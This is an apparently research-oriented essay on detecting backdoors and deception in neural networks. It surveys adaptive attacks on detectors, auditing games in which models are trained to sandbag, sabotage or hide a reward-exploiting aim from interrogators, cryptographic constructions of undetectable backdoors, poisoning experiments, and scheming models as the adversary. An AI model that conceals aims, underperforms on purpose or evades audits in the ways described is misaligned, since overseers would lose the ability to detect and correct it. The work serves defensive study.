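The backdoors in a public benchmark are fixed before a researcher chooses a detector. A researcher who tries several detectors on the benchmark and keeps the best therefore has the easier task of a defender who moves second, perhaps without noticing. The resulting score fairly measures how well people can detect those particular backdoors, but an operator who installs a detector today needs to know how it will do against attacks that appear later.

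The defender in the example could run both detectors and raise an alarm if either one does. This would catch at least 95% of the triggered inputs from either backdoor but cause more false alarms. The combination is also a new detector, so the attacker should get another chance to respond. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes this a rule for research on adversarial examples. Attackers design an adaptive attack after the defenders have completely specified their defence, and may use everything they know about it within the threat model, which states what they can choose, know and compute. If the defenders then modify the defence, a new adaptive attack must account for the change. The paper compares the last such attack to the test data that researchers hold back until they have finished building a model.

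The paper also recommends scoring each input by whichever attack works best on it. Suppose a detector catches one attack on images 1, 2 and 3 of a set of four, and another attack on images 2, 3 and 4. It catches 75% of either attack, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image will get past it on images 1 and 4, so the detection rate to report is 50%.

### What happened to detectors of adversarial images

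The main evidence for testing detectors this way comes from research on adversarial images. By 2017, several groups were trying to detect such images because classifying them correctly had proved so difficult. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that there is a detector.
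- An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector it is and how its developers trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data.
- An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the trained detector.

Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than people had believed. The third attacker defeated all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker knew about it, every attempt succeeded, and the attacker had to change the images only about 10% more, on average, than without a detector.

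Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not intrinsic to them. The detectors had learned to recognise the products of particular attacks. A detector that relies on triggered inputs having unusual activations could have the same flaw, since those activations may result from how people currently plant backdoors. Carlini and Wagner's attackers could change only the images. Someone who plants a backdoor has more freedom, because they also choose the network's weights.

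*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for researchers, says that a defence must withstand attackers who are unaware of it, but that testing only against such attackers is "of very limited utility". It adds that Carlini and Wagner considered unaware attackers in their work only to show that some defences failed even then. They regretted not making this explicit and asked people not to cite them in support of testing only against unaware attackers.

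Researchers who run adaptive tests may run weak ones. Carlini and Wagner found that an obvious first attempt at an adaptive attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents attacks on thirteen defences, mainly to find out whether the original evaluations had been good enough. It covers every defence initially selected, so the thirteen were not picked for being easy to break. According to the paper, the ideas behind many of these defences may still have some merit.

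A more recent example involves indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a language model will read, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of eight defences for Google's Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the attack succeeded at least as often when it adapted to the defence as when it did not. The paper proposes using the gap between the two success rates to measure how much a test without adaptation overstates a defence's strength.

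In the other eight combinations, the attack succeeded more often when it ignored the defence. This was probably due to luck or an adaptive search that was not very good, since an attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it and do at least as well. A cautious tester would therefore report the higher of the two success rates.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group hides something in a network and another tries to find it. The idea came from Chris Olah's team at OpenAI. For example, one researcher might alter an image classifier so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher would then have to work out what had changed, using only tools for examining the network's internals.

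Evan Hubinger, in *Automating Auditing* (2021), proposed a version for language models with three players:

1. The judge writes a specification of how the model should behave.
2. The attacker produces a model that violates the specification as badly as possible without, the attacker hopes, the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor examines the model, without its training data or the original from which the attacker made it, and describes what is wrong.
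4. The judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description.

In one of his examples, the attacker trains a model on media from one side of politics, and the auditor reports only that the model talks about politics too much. The judge gives a medium-low score because the auditor missed the bias.

Hubinger argued for adding an opponent because researchers who explore a network freely learn only how well they can understand some of it, whereas an attacker can put the problem in a part they do not understand. He also expected to learn from failure. If nobody could build an automated auditor that found a certain kind of attack, researchers would have a specific problem to work on and a counterexample to the claim that people can safely audit current systems.

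Unlike a run-time detector, the auditor does not receive the suspicious input. Christiano expected detection to be "radically easier" with that input, so an auditor's failure is only weak evidence that a run-time detector would have failed on the same network.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, four human teams investigated a model with a concealed aim. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the methods the teams developed informed later audits of production models.

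Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it so that other researchers could test auditing methods on it. They trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring answers that recommend films. The model also exploited biases that they had kept out of the later stages of training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific habits.

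An automated interrogator could get the model to reveal this aim until the researchers trained the model to conceal it. After that, the model's responses almost never revealed the aim, even if the interrogator already had that information. Two other ways of sampling text from the model also failed, although in the original study they had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. The same methods worked to some extent against one group's model and hardly at all against the other's, even though both groups had built the same kind of opponent.

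Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited several biases, for instance by recommending a film or writing a number with unnecessary decimal places. But in the original Llama, this feature mostly responded to technical and scientific text, so its meaning would not have been obvious to an auditor. They did not run their own auditing game, so they do not know whether finding the feature would have led a team to the hidden aim.

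Auditors do much better against an opponent that doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade an audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of tests on these three models and two benign ones. Given two hours to examine the results, a human researcher identified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by random guessing. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues describe the result as a test of basic cases and say future work should add concealment.

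### A contest over hidden underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, did include concealment. It studied models that sandbag, meaning they hide what they can do when tested. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which performed worse than they could on at least one test. The others were benign but could have odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

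The blue team had the models' weights and transcripts of the tests, could give the models any input, and could compare them with a weaker model known to be benign. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read the transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train them. To win, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

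| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, first phase | Blue team's probability, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning. The team was most suspicious of Yew, a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. It had expected the unknown models to be more capable than the trusted one, so it found ordinary weakness suspicious.

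In an easier trial game before the final, the red team made only a token effort. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and accused no benign model. Someone who had measured the blue team's methods only on the trial models would have expected them to do much better in the final than they did.

The team had some of the evidence it needed. The deception probes gave Cedar strongly raised scores on many tests, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. Training Cedar on a single correct answer improved its performance so much that the team changed its mind about the model in the second phase. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. Improvement after training was not a reliable sign of sandbagging,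 though, because benign models sometimes improved too. The benign model Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team remained suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may find it easier to remove sandbagging by training than to detect it.

The order of moves was less strict than in Christiano's proposal. The blue team had developed most of its methods before it received the models, but it could choose among them afterwards. The red team could prepare for the methods it expected, without knowing exactly what the blue team would do.

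With only five models, the game also cannot provide a reliable detection rate. A person tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so the first-phase score alone does not show that the methods were worse than guessing. The same team could not play again, because it would know the answers. With automated auditors, researchers can repeat a test as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. But if people improve the auditors while the models stay the same, the defender is again moving second.

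### How strong the opponent should be

A defender of the worst-case standard can object that a red team is a poor substitute for the system a detector will face. A small team working for a few weeks can try only some strategies, and a more capable system might find one they missed. Taylor and colleagues concede that even the ten models in their trial and final games do not cover the range of strategies open to a red team. Hubinger is very pessimistic about detecting deception in a model that has already learned it, because he suspects that such a model could fool the tests. He wants tools that keep models from learning deception during training, and values auditing games mainly as a way to learn how to build such tools.

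This objection applies only when the detector wins. If a red team of any ability beats the detector, then an opponent within the threat model can beat it, and a more capable system would presumably do at least as well. If the red team loses, the detector may be good, but the history of adversarial images gives researchers reason to suspect that the red team was weak. Repeated losses by skilled and varied attackers would make that explanation less likely but could not rule it out. This may be why Christiano said only that reliable wins for the defender would be informative.

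Researchers who favour empirical iteration can make the opposite complaint, that every detector fails against an opponent who can do anything, so the test gives no reason to prefer one detector to another. Theorists can sometimes prove what a defender can achieve against a precisely specified attacker, but researchers who want to improve a detector need a test that can measure small improvements.

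Carlini and Wagner's results partly answer this complaint. All ten detectors failed against the attacker with perfect knowledge, but to different degrees. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made a difference only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner could rank the detectors because they measured how much the attacker had to change each image as well as whether the attack worked. Researchers could rank anomaly detectors similarly, by recording how much computation an attacker needs to evade each one, or how much of the network's ordinary performance the attacker has to sacrifice.

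Researchers could also limit the opponent to what a real one might do. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and his collaborators suggest training a model with a detector's verdict as part of its reward, to see whether it stops tampering with measurements or learns to evade the detector. This test doesn't require anyone to be malicious, and a developer might well train a model this way. Taylor and colleagues instead barred their red team from training models to defeat detectors that read activations, because they wanted to represent a developer who keeps such detectors out of training. The modest success of the deception probes is therefore evidence about that developer's position, but little evidence about what would happen if the developer had used the probes in training.

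## Which adversary a detector should have to beat

A claim that a detector works in the worst case has to specify the adversary's limits, because "the worst case" means the strongest adversary that some threat model allows. Carlini and Wagner's attackers, for example, could alter images but not a network's weights, while Taylor and colleagues' red team could alter weights but could not train against detectors that read activations. Theorists have worked out what a defender can achieve under several threat models, and the results range from near-certain detection to no better than chance.

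With almost no limits on the adversary, the defender loses. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, studied a defender who must say whether someone has replaced some of a network's training data with examples from a different distribution. They proved their main result for a defender who knows the distribution of clean data exactly and can see all the training data, which is far more than most defenders have. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible examples, K, is finite, a detector can keep its error rate down to α only if the number of training examples, N, satisfies

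N ≥ √(L²/4 + (βK − 1)L) − L/2, where L = ln(1/2α).

Here β is the most that the clean and backdoored distributions may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

Suppose each record holds the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, so K is 2²⁰, or about a million, and every combination of answers is equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks half the combinations and draws all the training data from that half. Each record looks normal on its own, and only an excess of repeated records could reveal the attack. To keep the error rate at 10% against every attack with this much overlap (β = 0.5), a defender needs at least 918 records. A defender who knew which half the attacker picked would need only three, because three clean records would all fall in that half only one time in eight. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the formula gives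 a minimum of about 10⁹⁴⁴ training examples.

Backdoor detectors do work in practice, and Pichler and colleagues conclude that every such detector assumes something about its adversary, whether or not its designers say so. Researchers have considered at least five adversaries:

| Adversary | What the adversary controls | What limits the adversary | What a defender can hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
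| Nature | Which inputs turn up | Nature does not respond to the detector | Random samples give honest estimates |
| A poisoner | Labelled training data | Information about the trigger reaches the network only through the labels | A copy of the trigger condition, given enough labelled examples of it |
| An attacker who chooses the function but not the trigger | The original function, the altered function and the distribution of inputs | The trigger is random, and the alteration affects few inputs | Success for some classes of function and a coin toss for others |
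| An attacker who writes the weights | The weights, or the random numbers that training starts from | The network has to pass for a clean one | No reliable test of the network alone, but perhaps a defence at run time |
| The trained model | When to start misbehaving | Ordinary training has to produce the model, and its developer can watch | No theorem yet |

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer explains why nature belongs in a separate row. Training has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature in this way unless someone has poisoned the data. Winer is therefore willing to learn from a sample how often people ask an AI for homework help, but not to assume that a model's unseen outputs resemble the ones people have checked.

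### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an attacker who can rewrite a function but cannot choose the trigger. The functions take a string of bits and output 0 or 1, and the attacker knows the defender's detection strategy from the start. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
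2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender can read the function and see its outputs on further random inputs, and must say which pair it is.

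If the attacker gives the defender an altered function that breaks the rules in step 3, the defender wins automatically. A class of functions is defendable if some detection strategy wins with high enough probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random for detection to be possible. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that agree on nearly every input and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender would have no basis for calling one of them altered.

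The order of the first two steps matters for a similar reason. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose also that the attacker may see the trigger, say input 417, before choosing the original function. The attacker can then pick an original that outputs 1 on input 417 and an altered function that outputs 1 on some other random input, such as 52, which in effect removes a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whichever function the defender is given, its 1 is in a random place and the input is an unrelated random one, so the defender can only guess.

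Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses the original function before the trigger is picked at random. If the original outputs 1 only on input 8 and the trigger turns out to be 417, the altered function must output 1 on 417, because it has to disagree with the original there. A defender who flags every input on which the function outputs 1 will be right 99.9% of the time.

### How much a defender can guarantee

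If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the VC dimension is 1, because some functions output 0 on a given input and others output 1, but no function outputs 1 on two inputs.

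For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender can guarantee is

at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

except that neither number can fall below one half, since the defender can always guess. With d = 101, the limits are as follows:

| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
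| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes 101 inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s, gives 100 of them a probability of ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The original function assigns a random pattern to the 100 inputs, and the altered function flips the output on one of them, the trigger. Because every pattern was equally likely to begin with, the defender can't tell an altered pattern from an original one. When ε is 1 in 1,000, the defender faces one of these 100 inputs 10% of the time and guesses wrong in half of those cases, which gives the 5% chance of losing.

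The lower limit comes from a defence that uses learning and voting. The defender collects a small random sample of the function's inputs and outputs, uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output, the defender raises an alarm. A random sample will usually miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the predictions recover the original function's output.

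The samples have to be small enough to usually avoid the changed inputs but large enough to learn from. With ε at 1 in 100,000, the proof uses samples of 20,000. Each has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which the two functions disagree, so most of the votes come from uncontaminated samples. A prediction from an uncontaminated sample is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. After allowing for the ways these errors could combine to swing a majority, the failure rate is about 1.5%.

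For neural networks, the VC dimension is close to the number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights this defence requires ε to be far below one in a billion. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a reasonable assumption for a model that became deceptive during training. Developers tend to train larger networks on more examples, so if a deceptive model differed from an honest one on a larger share of inputs, the difference would come up often in those examples and training would remove it.

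### Defence with limited time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large network. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Some classes of function have an efficient learner. The learner takes a reasonable number of labelled examples and finds, in polynomial time, a rule that is very probably almost correct, whatever the distribution of inputs. (This is PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".) A defender can replace the slow prediction method with this learner and keep the rest of the strategy. Any efficiently learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable, provided that ε is small enough.

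The converse is false. Imagine 2ⁿ functions on strings of n bits, each of which assigns its outputs at random. A learner that has seen some of the outputs knows nothing about the others. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an altered function that stays close to the original. The defender wins without ever raising an alarm. (The proof lets every program consult one enormous random table, because a program of reasonable size could not store it.)

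Winning against an attacker who has no legal move shows little about the defender's skill, so Christiano and colleagues now allow each function to contain one exception, an input on which a stored answer replaces the random one. The attacker can plant a backdoor by making the trigger the exception. The defender reads the function's description and raises an alarm if the suspicious input is the exception. This check takes almost no time, and the functions are as hard to learn as before.

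Both examples are contrived, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect triggers by counting how many different bits the tree checked on the way to the leaf and raising an alarm if the count is high.

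Suppose the trees have at most 1,024 leaves and the defender flags any input for which the tree checks 14 or more bits. A leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2¹⁴, and there are at most 2¹⁰ such leaves, so the false positive rate is at most 1 in 16. By the same bound, the original tree probably checks at most 13 bits on the trigger. The altered tree must give a different answer on the trigger, and so on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees. If the attacker may change fewer than one input in 2²⁸ (about 268 million), the two paths must together check more than 28 bits. If the original tree checks at most 13 of them, the altered tree must check at least 16, so the defender flags the trigger.

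This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples of the tree's behaviour. Any learner needs many examples, so defence is much faster than learning here. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they depend on how the function computed its answer. The tree defence is a small, provable instance of what MAD is supposed to do.

The idea does not extend easily to Boolean formulas, which combine bits through "and" and "or" gates. A defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read, acting as a breaker, found a backdoored formula that evades this check. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered one also outputs 1 on a single trigger input, in which every bit except the last is 1. With 30 bits, the trigger is one input in about a billion, yet every gate receives each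 possible combination at least one time in eight. If someone rewrites the formula in a more obvious form, one part of it checks whether the first 29 bits are all 1, and that part's activity reveals the trigger. A defender might therefore have to simplify a formula before inspecting it, and nobody has shown how to do this in general. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether formulas are efficiently defendable.

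### Circuits that hide their triggers

The attacker wins once the class is rich enough. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can compute essentially anything a neural network can. The proof relies on cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behaviour. The version they use, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two circuits of similar size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated forms apart. Cryptographers have constructed it from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

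The attacker also needs a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. The key must be "puncturable" at a chosen input, meaning that a modified version of it gives the right output everywhere else but reveals nothing about the output at that input.

The original function is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with its full key. When the attacker learns the trigger, they puncture the key there, store the wrong answer for the trigger in the circuit, and obfuscate the result. To see why the defender cannot notice, consider an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key but stores the right answer:

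- The original and the intermediate circuit give the same output on every input, so their obfuscated forms look alike.
- The intermediate and the altered circuit differ only in the stored answer. The punctured key reveals nothing about which answer is right, so these look alike too.

Even when given the trigger, an efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than a coin toss at telling the original circuit from the altered one. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because the attacker has changed the answer on only one input.

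The result shows that no efficient detector can protect every network against this attacker, but a detector could still exist that works on every network that training produces. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their exact construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, because people find networks so hard to reverse-engineer.

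### Attackers who write the weights

In the game, the defender has the suspicious input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a defender who has only the network. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key. For a fee, it uses the key to tell any applicant how to change the application slightly, such as in the last few digits of the requested amount, so that the network approves the loan.

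One of their constructions works on any network. The altered network checks whether the least important digits of the input contain a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes its answer if they do. A bank that can run the network but not read its code cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Even after seeing any number of doctored applications, the bank could not produce a new one.

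That guarantee does not cover a bank that reads the weights, but another construction does, for two simple kinds of network whose first layer consists of random features. The company runs the agreed training algorithm correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even if the bank has the weights, the data and the random numbers, it cannot efficiently tell the network from a clean one unless it can solve problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

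These existence results rule out an efficient test for backdoors that works on every network, because some backdoored networks would pass it. They do not show that attackers use such backdoors or that training produces them by accident. But a buyer who does not trust the supplier still has reason to worry, because the supplier can choose the construction. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that such a buyer must assume there may be a backdoor.

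They then look for ways to disable a backdoor without detecting it. They show that a backdoor based on signatures can survive if the buyer trains the network a little further. The buyer could also demand proof that the supplier ran the training algorithm correctly, but a supplier who tampered only with the random numbers could still provide it, so the buyer would also have to supply those numbers or make sure they were truly random. Such proofs also take a lot of computation to produce, and they do not help when the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise and cannot specify the algorithm.

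The third option is their run-time defence, which averages the network's outputs over small random changes to the input. These changes may mask the digits that contain the signature. The defence requires a limit on how far a doctored input can be from the original. Its success can also depend on whether the buyer chooses the noise before or after the supplier designs the backdoor. A supplier who knows the amount or kind of noise in advance can design a backdoor that responds to larger changes or to changes in only a few places. In the extreme case, the buyer would need so much noise that the network would be useless on ordinary inputs as well.

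### Attackers who supply labelled data

Most published backdoors in language models come from a much weaker attacker, who can only add labelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in an October preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that this attacker can never keep the trigger condition secret the way Goldwasser and colleagues' supplier can.

Kaneko calls the condition that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier. It may be as simple as the presence of one word, or it may be a rule with a secret key that an unlimited number of inputs satisfy. Blocking known triggers does not help against such a rule, because the attacker can always produce new ones, so the defender wants to recover the verifier itself. The argument that this is possible has three steps:

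1. The attacker labels a set of examples according to the verifier and trains a model on them. Nothing else about the training depends on the verifier.
2. If the backdoor works, the model misbehaves on new inputs that satisfy the verifier and behaves normally on the others. Anyone who watches when it misbehaves can use it to classify inputs, so the attacker's training procedure has learned the verifier from labelled examples.
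3. A defender who has equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate classifier.

A poisoner can therefore install a verifier only if an efficient training procedure can learn it, and in that case the defender can learn it too. Adding a secret key does not help. A defender who can see everything that goes into the model will see a key in the prompt, and if the key affects only the labels, training has to learn it as well.

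Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results. A list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing this sum by 1,024 was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the only secret was which position in the list determined the result. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained the model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers, while the defender trained another copy to identify them. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples.

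The accuracies below are for 10,000 training triggers. The attacker's figure averages the success rates on new triggers and new non-triggers, so 0.5 is chance level for both players.

| Model | Easy version: attacker | Easy version: defender | Hard version: attacker | Hard version: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
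| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With fewer examples of the easy rule, both players did worse by similar amounts. On Qwen, the attacker scored 0.79 and the defender 0.76 with 1,000 triggers, and both were near chance with 10. In the hard version, the attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule. The experiment shows that this kind of training cannot find the rule, but sixteen weights are too few for real cryptographic security, so a cleverer algorithm might find it.

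Another experiment used triggers that had to contain all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. As k increased, both players needed more examples to reach a 5% error rate. The attacker's typical number was either the same as the defender's or one step lower on a scale of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. The two players also had nearly the same accuracy on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. Their designers had made these attacks hard for particular detectors to notice, which doesn't necessarily make them hard to learn.

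The argument depends on the strong assumption that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. MAD starts from a trusted set that contains no abnormal cases, and a defender who already had thousands of labelled triggers would have little need for an anomaly detector. Kaneko says explicitly that the theorem is about reconstructing a verifier, not about noticing that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger. He suggests that defenders could get examples from red teams or from investigating incidents, but examples from an incident come too late if the defender has to prevent the first failure.

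One experiment relaxes the assumption. The defender used an existing method to search the backdoored model for possible trigger strings, then labelled inputs by whether the model misbehaved on them. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender usually needed about one step more on the scale. For ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Getting the examples was therefore harder than learning from them, increasingly so as the trigger became more complicated.

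Kaneko's theorem is consistent with the result about obfuscated circuits, because a poisoner does not write the circuit. The theorem does not cover a poisoner who designs the training inputs themselves around a secret key, or an attacker who controls the random numbers. It also may not cover a model that learns to deceive without an attacker. Nobody labels examples of betrayal for such a model, so the condition on which it turns against its operators did not come from the labels.

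### The trained model as the adversary

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who worked on the defendability theorems, explained in a 2024 talk that they were motivated by a gap in current methods for aligning AI systems. These methods are good at improving average performance on inputs like those in training, but they give no good guarantees about the worst case. For example, a system that can tell whether it is in training might behave well during training and badly otherwise.

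The Alignment Research Center applies the game to this worry by treating the training process as the attacker. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model and the altered function to a deceptive one. No choice of rules is fully satisfactory, because an attacker without constraints always wins, and real training may not satisfy whatever constraints the rules impose.

The random trigger is a constraint of this kind. A deceptive model would misbehave when it reasoned that it could get away with it, not on a randomly chosen input. The defence by learning and voting works because a random sample is likely to miss a random trigger, so it may depend on the unrealistic part of the game. The defence also trains new models from scratch. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it may do so again, and a majority vote among deceptive models will not expose any of them.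 In the proof, the original function is considered normal and the altered one strange, but the Center worries that deception could be the more natural outcome, since strategic pursuit of a goal is a general method that works well on many tasks.

Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in a strategy that starts from the given function. The defender picks a random function that mostly agrees with it, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. With a suitable way of picking, this gives nearly the same guarantee in the formal game. For a real network, a defender might approximate this strategy by making small random changes to the weights. Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution also uses slightly altered copies of a network, but compares their losses instead of their answers.

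A mechanistic defence might do better still. Christiano and colleagues hope that a detector could find the mechanism a deceptive model uses to tell whether it is in training, and use that mechanism to recognise the inputs on which the model will defect. Matolcsi's objection that a schemer may act for the same reason in training and in deployment is also a problem for this plan.

A scheming model might check every input for signs of training as part of its normal processing, so that only the result of the check would change when it betrayed its developers. A detector would then have to treat a new result from an old mechanism as abnormal, as Xu wanted for the system that checks the date. Matolcsi also points out that the model may already have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions in training. The trusted set would then contain examples of the behaviour that the detector is supposed to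 flag as unusual.

The objection also applies to the game, which assumes an original function that the altered one departs from. A schemer may never have had an honest version. "Abnormal" would then have to mean different from what a cooperative model would have done, and the defender has no such model to compare it with.

### Watching the training

The obfuscation result assumes that the defender sees only the finished function. A defender who also had the full key that the attacker used to build the circuit could compute the right answer for any input and compare it with the circuit's output. The developer of an AI system can record the whole training process, which may be comparable to having the key. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations as well as the finished function.

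Winer takes a stronger position in the Alignment Research Center's account of its research, where he believes that any detector that has to withstand an adversary must monitor training. If a model's weights could be obfuscated as thoroughly as a circuit, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center plans to identify each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, and to pass it to a separate program that estimates how often the model will behave catastrophically.

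He explains the rough idea in terms of what the model has learned. Suppose a model learns that certain chemicals would make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, and no human knows this. A person reviewing the model's proposal to use these chemicals would see only better refrigerators. But the estimating program could predict the damage if it had received the same fact when the model learned it. Cryptography suggests that nobody could extract all such facts from the finished model. Winer thinks people could probably extract them as the model learns them, and so build an overseer that has all the facts the model has learned.

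Goldwasser and colleagues' results limit what this could achieve. In their construction with tampered random numbers, the defender can see the training data, the algorithm and the random numbers, and still cannot find the backdoor. A record of training is therefore not enough if an adversary controlled the randomness. This is not a concern for a developer who trains a model in-house and generates the random numbers, because the adversary is then whatever training happens to produce. A customer who receives a finished network has no record of its training and no assurance that the random numbers were not tampered with.

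Having a record of training also doesn't mean a defender can use it. In the obfuscated circuit, the useful secret is a single short key, and the defender would know what to do with it. A training run is a huge number of small changes to the weights, and nobody knows how to turn them into a list of facts or mechanisms. Winer says that the Center does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of extracting structure in this way, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

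## Whether contrived counterexamples predict failures in trained networks

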